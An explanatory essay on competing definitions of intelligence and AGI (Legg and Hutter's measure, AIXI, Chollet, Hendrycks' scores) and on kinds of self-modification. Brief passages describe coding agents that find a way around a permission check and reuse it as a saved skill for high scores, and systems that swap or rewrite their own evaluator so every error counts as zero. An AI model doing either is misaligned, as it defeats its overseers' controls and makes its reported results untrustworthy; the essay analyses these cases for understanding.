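# Which capacities define intelligence, and whether general AI must be able to modify itself

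## What can change in a learning system, and how definitions of intelligence differ

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could handle a very wide range of tasks, rather than a single job such as playing chess. Several companies and many academic groups want to build AGI, but they disagree about what it is. Some define intelligence by how many tasks a system performs well. Others define it as the ability to learn and adapt, so a system that cannot yet do a task but learns it in an hour may be more intelligent than one that had the skill from the start. In 2026, one group that takes this view proposed a research goal called Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which measures a system by how quickly it acquires new skills.

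A separate disagreement is about how much of itself a general system must be able to change. Advocates of "seed AI", a program that starts simple and then improves its own design, think a general system must be able to revise the way it learns. Their opponents think people can design one good learning procedure and leave it fixed, and the system can acquire the rest through experience. The two disagreements are easy to confuse, partly because "learning" and "self-modification" can each refer to several different kinds of change inside a machine.

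### The parts that can change

Most current AI systems are built around a neural network, a program that turns an input into an output using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network answers an example, and the training software works out how each weight contributed to the error and shifts it slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, developers usually freeze the weights, so they no longer change while the system is in use. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this traditional arrangement "train-then-infer".

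A model with frozen weights can still get better at a task while it works. A large language model (a network that has learned to continue text) that is given three messages in an invented code, each with its solution, may well decode a fourth. This is called in-context learning, and it lasts only while the examples stay in the model's input. Continual learning is more demanding because the system has to acquire and keep new knowledge over a long period of use without losing the old. Neural networks tend to fail at this because a weight that changes to fit new data may no longer fit the old.

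The model often sits inside a scaffold, which is the ordinary program code, prompts and tools that turn it into an agent. In an agent that repairs software, the scaffold passes the model a bug report, runs the commands the model writes, and returns the results. A harness is the software researchers use to run a model on a benchmark. Because the harness also handles the model's memory of earlier steps, a benchmark score measures the performance of the model and harness together.

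The software-repair agent has at least seven parts that could change.

| Part | What it is | Example of a change | Reach of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working state | The current input and the network's passing internal activity | The agent reads an error message and tries another repair | The present task |
| Stored memory | Notes, records and saved skills outside the weights | It files a note that one library needs an older compiler | Any later task that calls up the note |
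| Weights | The numbers that training sets | Further training on past repairs shifts its habits | All later behaviour |
| Scaffold code | Code, prompts and tools around the model | It rewrites its own prompt or adds a search tool | Every task that runs through that code |
| Learning procedure | The rule that turns experience into changes in the system | It alters how it picks past repairs to train on | All later learning |
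| Goals | The outcomes the system works toward | It starts to aim at short repairs instead of correct ones | What it uses its skills for |
| Evaluator | The test or judge that decides which proposed changes stay | It swaps the test suite that new versions must pass | Which changes survive from then on |

A system modifies itself when it changes its own weights, code, learning procedure or goals. These changes differ so much that saying only that a system "modifies itself" conveys very little. An agent that retrains its weights on last month's repairs acquires new habits, but the way it learns stays the same. An agent that edits its scaffold can gain an ability overnight without changing any weights. A change of goals can leave every skill intact and still make the agent useless to its owner. An edit to the evaluator, which is usually code too, may bring no immediate improvement but changes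 what later counts as one.

How long a change lasts matters as much as where in the system it occurs. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, describe two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it and retains nothing, while the other saves it as a skill, earns a high score with it, and uses it again in later work. Gong and colleagues call a change within one episode "local improvement" and a change that carries over "persistent adaptation". They use "recursive development" only for systems that modify their procedures for generating, evaluating or admitting later updates. They treat how much of this process the system carries out by itself as a separate question, since people may still choose the tasks, supply the feedback or approve the result.

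Recursive self-improvement is improvement in which a retained change makes the system better at producing the next change. This requires improving the part of the system that proposes changes, which is distinct from the part that does the tasks. Gong and colleagues mention a coding agent that revises its own orchestration code, with a reported gain on benchmarks. They decline to call it recursive on that evidence alone, because a better benchmark score does not show that the revision had any effect on later updates.

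Some improvement involves no lasting change to the system. For example, a model can produce fifty answers and pick the most common, or search longer before answering. Niu and colleagues distinguish this use of extra computation from learning, which makes a lasting change to the model's state. They also treat separately the case where developers collect records from a system in use and train on them offline, since the improvement reaches users only through that later training.

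### A tracker with three things to change

A very small program has the same layers. Suppose it must follow a quantity, say the temperature of a tank, from a series of readings. It keeps an estimate, and after each reading it moves the estimate a fraction *a* of the way toward that reading:

new estimate = old estimate + *a* × (reading − old estimate)

Suppose the quantity stays at 0 for a long time and then jumps to 10. Each reading multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − *a*, so after *n* readings the estimate is 10 × (1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ). After ten readings, the tracker's estimate is 6.5 if *a* = 0.1 and 9.99 if *a* = 0.5.

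When the readings are noisy, the fast tracker's estimate varies more because each reading moves it further. If the estimate has variance *V* and the noise has variance *N*, *V* settles at the value that one more step leaves unchanged, *V* = (1 − *a*)²*V* + *a*²*N*, which gives *V* = *N* × *a*/(2 − *a*). *V* is therefore 0.05*N* for *a* = 0.1 and 0.33*N* for *a* = 0.5.

Which setting is better depends on how often jumps occur. With a noise variance of 1, the slow tracker accumulates a total squared error of about 426 while catching up after a jump of 10, compared with about 33 for the fast one. In quiet periods, the slow tracker's squared error is lower by 0.28 per reading. Its total error is therefore lower only if jumps come more than about 1,400 readings apart.

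The example shows the difference between competence and adaptation, which people in this dispute often blur. Competence is how well a system performs now, regardless of how it gained that ability. Adaptation is change in a system that is caused by its experience and makes it perform better in the conditions it meets. After a long calm, the slow tracker is more competent than the fast one, but the fast one adapts sooner when the calm ends. A one-line program that always prints 10 is more competent than either while the quantity stays at 10, but it never adapts.

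When the tracker runs normally, it changes only its estimate. The learning procedure, the formula with its value of *a*, stays fixed. A more elaborate program could also tune *a*, raising it when several errors in a row have the same sign, which suggests the estimate is lagging, and lowering it when the signs alternate. If tuning *a* over many different tanks helped the program learn faster on the next one, this would be a small case of meta-learning, which means using experience of many tasks to improve the learning procedure.

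The program could also replace the formula. For example, a new rule could average all readings since the last jump and start over whenever a reading differs from that average by more than five standard deviations of the noise. After the jump to 10, this rule recovers at once, and after a hundred readings its variance is 0.01, well below what either tracker reaches. But if the quantity rises by 0.01 per reading, the new rule is about 1.0 behind after 200 readings, while the old formula with *a* = 0.1 lags by only 0.09. A program that swaps rules therefore needs an evaluator, and which rule it keeps will depend on whether the test data contain jumps or slow drift. If the program may also rewrite the evaluator, it can define every error as zero and accept any rule.

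The line between tuning a learning rule and replacing it is blurry. Averaging *n* readings is the same as setting *a* to 1/*n*, and starting afresh is the same as setting *a* to 1, so a program that can tune *a* flexibly enough would arrive at the "new" rule without replacing anything. Two people watching the same program can disagree on whether it revised its learning procedure or ran a fixed one, because they draw the boundary of the procedure in different places.

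### Where the quarrel over definitions comes from

Psychologists were debating how to define intelligence before electronic computers existed. The *Journal of Educational Psychology* published the views of fourteen leading investigators in 1921, and in 1986 Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman collected those of twenty-four experts. Accounts of the 1921 symposium differ in emphasis. Urbina and Dillon (2024), in *Intelligence*, report that most contributors equated intelligence with one or more specific abilities and that others stressed adapting or learning. Sternberg and Kaufman, in *Human Abilities*, report that the contributors emphasized the ability to learn and to adapt to the environment.

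Both positions appear in the first pages of the symposium *Intelligence and Its Measurement*. Thorndike defined intellect by performance, as "the power of good responses from the point of view of truth or fact". He doubted that intellect was one thing. The child who is best of a thousand at mental multiplication will not be best at verbal puzzles, he wrote, and he expected such differences to remain even if all thousand children had identical training. Lewis Terman, the next contributor, discussed William Stern's definition of intelligence as general adaptability to new problems and conditions of life. He agreed with Ernst Meumann's criticism that this definition gives no clue for judging the value of different kinds of adaptation. People still make this objection to definitions based on adaptation, because a system can adapt very quickly to something that nobody cares about.

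Experts still disagreed in 1986, when Sternberg and Detterman's volume used fifty-five categories or combinations of categories to sort twenty-four definitions. Urbina and Dillon think opinions may have diverged further since 1921. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered some seventy definitions from psychologists, dictionaries and AI researchers. Woodrow's is the purest statement of the learning view: "the capacity to acquire capacity". Henmon included both the capacity for knowledge and the knowledge one possesses.

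### Two axes for sorting definitions

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the modern definitions along two axes. The first is whether the AI can already do tasks or can learn to do them. The second is the range of tasks: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

Some definitions of intelligence are based on what a system can do and others on how it learns, and they vary in the range of tasks they cover. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by what it can do on important human tasks, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues also define it by what it can do, but across the human range, requiring the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as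 an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their range is the widest, since their formal version covers every environment that a computer could simulate. AI researcher François Chollet bases his definition on learning, defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence is also based on learning, and its range includes useful tasks beyond human ability.

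The axes are not independent. Goldfeder and colleagues read Legg and Hutter as valuing ability over adaptability, but Legg and Hutter regard learning and adapting as implicit in their definition, because an agent needs them to succeed in many environments. No designer can equip an agent in advance for every possible environment, so doing well toward the "anything" end requires learning. With a short list of known tasks, an agent can do well without learning. A chess program, for example, can play superbly without learning anything while it plays.

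Goldfeder and colleagues also take a side in the dispute. They require a definition to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and they reject the rival definitions for failing at least one of these tests. They judge several inconsistent only because those definitions call human abilities "general", which is an objection to a word. Their map of the definitions is useful without these verdicts, but it leaves out self-modification. A tracker with *a* fixed at 0.5 learns, so someone can define intelligence as the ability to learn and still think a fixed learning procedure is enough.

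### What makes one definition better than another

Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher of science, faced a similar problem with the word "probability". In a 1950 book he set out a method he called explication, which replaces an inexact concept with a more exact one that serves a purpose. He offered four criteria for a good replacement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap explains them, and Chen (2026) applies them to intelligence in *On the universal definition of intelligence*.

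- **Similarity to ordinary use.** The new concept should fit most cases in which people used the old one, though considerable differences are permissible. Biologists gained by no longer counting whales as fish. Defining intelligence as one's time over 100 metres, Chen's example, fails here.
- **Exactness.** The rules for using the concept should be clear enough to connect it with other scientific concepts. A definition that rests on "understanding" passes the vagueness along.
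- **Fruitfulness.** The concept should help people to formulate general laws. Chen checks whether researchers can test for it at reasonable cost and whether the test results carry over to performance in the real world.
- **Simplicity.** This one is secondary, and mainly decides between candidates that do about equally well on the rest.

The criteria conflict. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. This definition is simple, and it gave psychologists numbers that correlate with success at school. But under this definition, infants, animals and anyone else who cannot take the test have no intelligence, and, as Chen points out, machines are scored on a scale that testers derived from the spread of human results.

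Carnap thought an explication could be more or less satisfactory, but not correct. The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a loose concept with a more precise one changes the subject. Carnap answered that many philosophical problems arise because ordinary words are loose, and disappear once the words are tightened. Strawson's objection still has some force for AI. A company that replaces "intelligence" with "economically valuable work" gets something it can measure, but may then announce progress toward something few people meant by "intelligence".

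Carnap argued that people were using the word "probability" for two concepts, the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no broader concept covered both. "Intelligence" may likewise name two separate concepts, competence and adaptation. If so, much of the disagreement would be about which of the two a given claim needs. Legg and Hutter would object, since they think one definition can cover both.

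People who use the four criteria still reach different definitions. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, used them to assess the leading definitions and chose "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Chen applied the same criteria to six definitions, including environmental adaptation and learning efficiency, and favoured the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the predictions.

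## The view that intelligence is success across many tasks

People who define intelligence by competence start from how everyone judges it in practice. We cannot see a colleague's reasoning, or a crow's, so we judge them by what they achieve. On this view, reasoning, planning and memory matter because they help an agent reach its goals, and an agent that reached the same goals by other means would be just as intelligent. Legg and Hutter (2007) defend this position at length in *Universal Intelligence*. They regard intelligence as the effect of such capacities and decline to list them, because the list would depend on the tasks and some machines may succeed through abilities that humans lack.

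One practical advantage of this view is that a single scale can cover a dog, a robot and a chess program, whereas an IQ score only compares a person with other people. Another is that it avoids arguments about what goes on inside the system. Critics object that a machine might perform well without understanding anything. Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding makes a measurable difference in some well-defined situation, a broad enough measure already includes it. If it makes no difference anywhere, engineers who want powerful and flexible machines can ignore it.

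Even a simple game can reward learning. In one that Legg and Hutter describe, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, "one" is the best guess and is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, "one" is right in only 32% of rounds and "two" in 64%. Across fair coins, coins biased to heads and coins equally biased to tails, a player who always says "one" is right 38% of the time on average. A player who counts the results and switches to the most frequent one approaches 59%, so a tester who looked only at the winnings would still rank the learner higher.

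### Legg and Hutter's measure

To turn this idea into a formula, Legg and Hutter first put every task into the same format, in which an environment and an agent take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The reward replaces instructions because a test for animals or simple programs cannot assume that they understand language. The agent always aims to collect as much reward as possible, but what earns reward differs between environments.

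Legg and Hutter then need a number for success in a single environment. Suppose one agent immediately finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns at 0.2 each and earns 1.0 per turn from then on. After 100 turns the first has 90 and the second has 36, but after 1,000 turns the second is ahead by 936 to 900. Which is better depends on how much early reward counts relative to later reward. Legg and Hutter build this weighting into the environments' rewards. They admit only environments whose total reward over all time cannot exceed 1, so an environment in which speed matters gives more reward for early success.

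Legg and Hutter include only environments that a computer could simulate, because no computer could run a test in the others and most of those would have little structure to learn. Games of chance are included, because a program can specify the odds without predicting the outcome.

There are infinitely many computable environments, so the measure cannot give them all equal weight. Legg and Hutter take their weights from Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but nobody who writes intelligence tests would mark 58 correct. For simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given output. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them,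 while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. The result is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summing over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1.
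- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment to a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. It equals the chance that K(μ) coin flips would happen to spell out that program.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.

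IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue earns little reward in any other. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation and usually repeats it. A learner that remembers two turns scores higher because it can discover, for example, that alternating between two actions earns reward. One that also plans ahead scores higher still because it will climb a slide for no immediate reward to collect a larger reward on the way down.

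### What weighting by simplicity does

Suppose only three environments existed, with shortest programs of one, two and three bits. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist scores 0.9 in the simplest environment and 0.2 in each of the others, while a generalist scores 0.6 in all three.

Specialist: 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.2 + 1/8 × 0.2 = 0.525

Generalist: 1/2 × 0.6 + 1/4 × 0.6 + 1/8 × 0.6 = 0.525

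The two agents tie under Legg and Hutter's weights, although most people who hear "a wide range of environments" would favour the generalist. With equal weights, the generalist would win by 0.60 to 0.43. Legg and Hutter give the simplest of the three environments more weight than the other two together, so an agent can make up for failing in most of the range by excelling in the simplest part.

The effect is much stronger in the full measure. An environment whose shortest program is 100 bits long can add at most 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10^(−31), to the score. The tasks people pay for, such as surgery or tax advice, would take far longer programs. Legg and Hutter argue that an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. This is plausible for an agent that learns, because skill at finding patterns in thousands of simple environments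 should also help in complex ones. But an agent could fail completely at one 100-bit task and lose almost none of its score, so the score is poor evidence about any single complicated job.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000, is the theoretical agent that maximises this measure. It starts with every computable environment as a possible description of the world and gives each a probability in proportion to its weight. After each turn, it lowers the probability of environments in which the outcome was unlikely and drops those in which it was impossible. It then calculates the expected reward over the whole future for each available action, averaged over the remaining environments, and takes the action with the highest average.

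Suppose AIXI must choose between two buttons and only three rules are possible: left always gives a reward (weight 1/2), the rewarded button alternates starting with left (1/4), or right always gives a reward (1/8). It presses left, since six-sevenths of the total weight is on rules that reward left first. If it gets a reward, the third rule is eliminated. The odds are then two to one that left will be rewarded again, so it presses left again. If that fails, only the alternating rule remains, and AIXI makes no more mistakes. It has learned the rule without any change to its own formula, and supporters of fixed learning procedures use this fact in their argument.

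No computer can run AIXI. To be sure of finding the shortest program that produces some output, one would have to rule out every shorter program. Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop, so a shorter program that is still running might yet print the right output. Even if every complexity were known, working through all possible futures would be far too slow. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves the stronger result that no program can even produce a series of guesses that is certain to settle eventually on AIXI's choice. A program can produce such a series for a version of AIXI that accepts slightly less than the best expected reward.

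For the same reason, nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter compare this with randomness, which mathematicians define as the absence of any pattern, although a real test can check for only a limited number of patterns. They suggest testing agents on a large sample of simulated environments and replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also counts a program's running time. Legg and Veness (2011) took up the problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that a practical test was not straightforward to build.

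José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, an earlier and narrower test, has people continue letter sequences of known complexity. For example, the next letter after a, a, z, c, y, e, x is g, because the sequence alternates between the series a, z, y, x and the series a, c, e, g. Legg and Hutter object that people taking the test only predict and never have to act.

### Scales that use humans as the standard

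In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "levels of AGI", a grid that separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it covers. Performance runs from level 0 (no AI) to level 5 (superhuman). The levels in between are Emerging, Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), Expert (the 90th) and Virtuoso (the 99th). *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a version of the grid that lists Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as narrow Virtuoso systems and shows that no general system has reached that level.

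These levels depend on performance, so a system could reach the top one without modifying itself. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) proposes a different set of levels, partly inspired by Morris and colleagues, that also measures progress toward AGI but reserves the highest level for a system that can develop itself without human intervention.

Google DeepMind's later paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes the levels as a first step and proposes a framework based on cognitive abilities. According to the summary in *Gubernaut* (2026), evaluators would test ten faculties, including learning, on tasks withheld from the developers, and compare the results with the spread of human scores. The score would not depend on how the system produces its answers.

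Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, propose a more specific standard, the well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. One standard version of the theory lists sixteen broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical ones such as touch and movement, arrange the rest into ten, and give each 10% of the total score, with 100% meaning AGI. They divide each ability into narrower ones and describe tasks that anyone can use to grade a system by hand.

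| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Work out the odds of a six among several dice | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits the available flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
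| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the story a user shared yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Say which flat shape folds into a given cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models score zero on long-term memory storage, which covers acquiring and keeping new information. GPT-5 also scores zero on a one-point item called adaptation, in which the subject sorts cards by an unstated rule and learns only whether each choice was right. These two items account for 11 of the 100 points, so a system that failed both could still reach 89%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend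 publishing the whole profile as well as the total. Although this definition is based on competence, a system cannot reach 100% without learning continually.

The overall score depends heavily on how graders combine the ten scores. Adding them lets strong mathematics offset missing memory. A geometric mean, which multiplies them, would give both GPT-5 and GPT-4 zero, because each scores zero on at least one ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the method with taking its list of abilities from a theory that its users cannot revise to suit themselves, but points out that they still choose how much weight each ability gets, how to adapt human tests to machines, and the conditions for memory tasks. The memory conditions matter because an agent whose scaffold saves notes might recall yesterday's story even though its model's weights are frozen. Hendrycks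 and colleagues regard long inputs and external search as workarounds that can hide a missing ability.

The scores describe models from 2023 and 2025, and researchers have continued to use them. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), for instance, takes its machine scores from the same table. The scores show how GPT-5 performed but provide little information about later models.

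### The argument that AI has already reached human level

Four months after Hendrycks and colleagues put GPT-5 a little over halfway to AGI, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that human-level AI had already arrived. The group, made up of two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, also judges intelligence by competence. They assume that humans have general intelligence and note that people have it in different degrees. They conclude that a machine need not surpass humans to have general intelligence, and that many features of human thinking are not essential to it.

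Chen and colleagues look for accumulating evidence instead of one decisive test, because that is how people judge one another. Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, summarises their three tiers. The first requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second expert performance such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving, and the third revolutionary discoveries of a kind few humans make. Chen and colleagues think the best language models meet the first two. They cite gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, help with proving theorems, and a Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

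The Turing test result is the weakest of these. Legg and Hutter complained years earlier that such tests reward a machine for imitating human failings, and they mention a judge who mistook a woman for a machine because she knew too much about Shakespeare. A machine that seems more human than humans do has probably learned what judges look for. The mathematical results are better evidence of competence, but Hendrycks and colleagues also give GPT-5 full marks for mathematics, so the two groups mostly disagree about whether a large gap in some other ability disqualifies a system.

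Chen and colleagues can point to people with severe amnesia, who may still talk and reason well and whom few would call unintelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that their standard is a healthy, well-educated adult, and that an assistant that forgets everything overnight does not meet it. Chen and colleagues also accuse sceptics of predicting failure just beyond whatever machines can currently do. This complaint is fair against critics who find a new obstacle after every success, but weaker against Hendrycks and colleagues, whose list comes from a theory of human abilities that predates language models.

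### A stored table of answers

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. It could pass a Turing test, but Block thought it would have no intelligence. His example is an objection to any definition based only on behaviour.

Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine would count as intelligent. If it succeeds across a huge range of environments, they do not care whether it uses a clever algorithm or an enormous table. They also reject definitions like Wang's, which make working with limited resources part of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

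A table with one answer per question would do badly in the coin game when the bias varies, because the best guess depends on earlier tosses. To do well across many environments, the table would need an entry for every possible history. With only two possible signals per turn, 300 turns would produce about 2 × 10^90 histories, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Such a table would respond to experience exactly as a learner does, since its entry after a run of heads would differ from its entry after mixed results. Block can still say that whoever filled in the table did the real thinking, but giving that person the credit does not make the machine any less capable.

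### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so changing the reference machine changes an environment's complexity by a limited number of bits. But each bit doubles or halves the environment's weight. In the example with three environments, a machine that reversed their order of simplicity would cut the specialist's score to 0.26 and leave the generalist's at 0.525.

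Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected little effect among highly intelligent agents if everyone used simple machines. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) call the measure "entirely subjective". They proved that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if one machine sets its beliefs and another sets the scoring weights. They also proved that any computable agent can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the scoring machine is chosen to suit it.

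The construction starts with any computable rule of behaviour, such as always pressing the left button. It adds an environment that behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule but never gives any reward again once the agent disobeys. On a suitable reference machine, this environment has so much weight that AIXI is almost certain disobeying would end its rewards. Obeying never provides evidence against this belief, because the punishing environment and the normal ones look the same until the agent disobeys. With the margin in the proof set at 0.01, AIXI's belief in the punishing environment stays at about 99%, and it expects a reward of at most 0.0099 from disobeying. AIXI therefore keeps pressing left as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.01 from doing so, even if the right button would give far more.

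This reference machine is contrived, as defenders can reply, but nobody has found a generally accepted way to pick a natural one. Leike and Hutter also note that AIXI does better if it explores more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its belief in that hypothesis, and acts for a while as if it were true. This helps an agent escape a bad starting belief, but the weights used to score the agent still depend on the reference machine.

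*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts performance across many environments as a standard but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for weighting those environments as the formula does. Without that justification, the weights are a judgement about which environments matter, much like Hendrycks and colleagues' decision to give each ability 10%. This objection refutes the claim that the formula provides one neutral scale of intelligence. It weakens much less the verbal definition and the finding that a flexible learner outranks Deep Blue, which Legg and Hutter say holds for most natural choices of machine.

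### Training on the tested tasks

A developer can also raise a system's score by training it on the tasks in the test. Psychologists who give IQ tests assume that the person taking the test is not a collection of special-purpose programs for answering IQ questions, but Legg and Hutter point out that a computer might be. They cite a 2003 program by Sanghi and Dowe as evidence that such a machine could get a respectable IQ score while being nearly useless at anything else.

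Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies sometimes train on material identical or very similar to the tests. They recommend rewording the questions or writing new ones of the same kind, which graders can do because the definition is a set of task descriptions, not a fixed set of questions. This catches a model that has memorised answers, but not one whose developers trained it on thousands of examples of every kind of task, because that model can do the tasks.

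Supporters of the competence view can reasonably say that this is no fault. People practise for exams too, and a client who needs a tax return does not mind how the accountant learned to prepare it. The objection would fail if the tests covered everything that anyone would ever want done. But tests cover a limited number of tasks, and a high score that developers achieved through training may not show how the system would handle a task they had not thought of. For this reason, Chollet instead measures how efficiently a system acquires skills. Legg and Hutter's formula avoids the problem in principle, since nobody can train a system on every computable environment separately. Any practical version would have to use a finite sample, however, and Legg and Hutter warn that testers who worked through the environments in order would have to reset the agent each time to stop it learning the pattern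 of the test.

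## The view that intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt

When a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. We cannot infer this about a chess program, since programmers may have written the skill into it. People who define intelligence as the ability to learn think that tests of competence fail to distinguish these cases. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, describes the mistake as confusing a process with its product. If an engineer works out how to solve one kind of IQ question and writes the method as a program, the intelligence was the engineer's, not the program's.

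Chollet argues that developers can "buy" skill at a task by building in knowledge of it or by adding training data. OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years' worth of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. However, it played a restricted version with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet does not object to these methods when the only goal is skill at one known task.

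### Chollet's formula

To measure how efficiently a system acquires skills, Chollet divides a machine into a learning system and the program that it produces for a particular task. In the case of a neural network, the training software is the learning system and the trained network, with its weights frozen, is the program. Skill belongs to the program, and intelligence to the learning system. His formula, in slightly simplified notation, is:

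Intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task.
- ω is the value that the tester places on reaching that level.
- C is a curriculum, the series of situations and feedback from which the system learns, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to θ, so a system that gets there in half its training runs loses about half its score.
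- GD is the generalisation difficulty. Take the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training. GD is the fraction of the shortest adequate solution that someone would still have to write, given that program and the system as it was before training.
- P stands for priors, the fraction of the solution that the system already contains before training.
- E stands for experience, the relevant information that is new to the system at each step of training, added up and divided by the length of the solution.

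Generalisation difficulty is the least familiar of these. A task has high generalisation difficulty when the shortest rule that fits the training data does poorly on the test. Chollet gives the example of a program that has to label points on a line true or false. In training, −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. One of the shortest rules that fit both points is "true if above zero", but it fails on the test point, −0.1, whose correct label is true. A program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearest one succeeds, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15. That program is longer and keeps information that was not needed in training.

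Suppose the shortest adequate solution to some task is 1,000 bits long and GD is 0.6. Two learners each start with 100 relevant bits, so P is 0.1. The quick one reaches the required skill after receiving 400 bits of relevant new information and scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1.2. The slow one fails to absorb much of what it sees, so the same facts still count as new when they recur. It receives 1,100 bits before it succeeds and scores 0.6/(0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5. A third system has the whole solution built in, so its P is 1. Its score is about zero, mainly because no part of the solution remains to be written and GD is therefore about zero.

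Chollet uses the same measure of program length as Legg and Hutter, but rejects their single scale for all possible agents. He thinks a measure of intelligence needs a stated range of tasks, and he proposes the human range because it is the only one people can currently assess. His formula compares the skill a system gains with the prior knowledge and experience it was given, and does not include whether the system altered its own learning procedure.

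### Wang's slope and Xu's search for a consensus

Pei Wang reached a similar view by a different route. In *Intelligence defined*, a section of his book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he contrasts intelligent systems with "instinctive" ones, which always give the same answer to the same problem. An intelligent system adapts, so its answers change with its experience. It also has to pursue its goals with insufficient knowledge and resources, like an emergency doctor who must act before all the tests are back. Wang thinks this restriction explains much of how human minds work, since a mind that always had enough knowledge and time would need few of our mental abilities.

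In *Intelligence as adaptation*, Wang pictures a system's ability to solve problems as a curve over time. A competence test measures the curve's height at one moment, but Wang defines intelligence as its slope. An instinctive system's curve is flat, so by this definition it has no intelligence, however many problems it can solve. Among people, the curve's height is a fair guide to its slope because babies start with much the same abilities. The original IQ score, which was mental age divided by actual age and multiplied by 100, relied on this. A ten-year-old with an IQ of 120 had learned as much as a typical twelve-year-old. Computers can start with any level of ability, so the height of a computer's curve at one moment reveals little about its slope.

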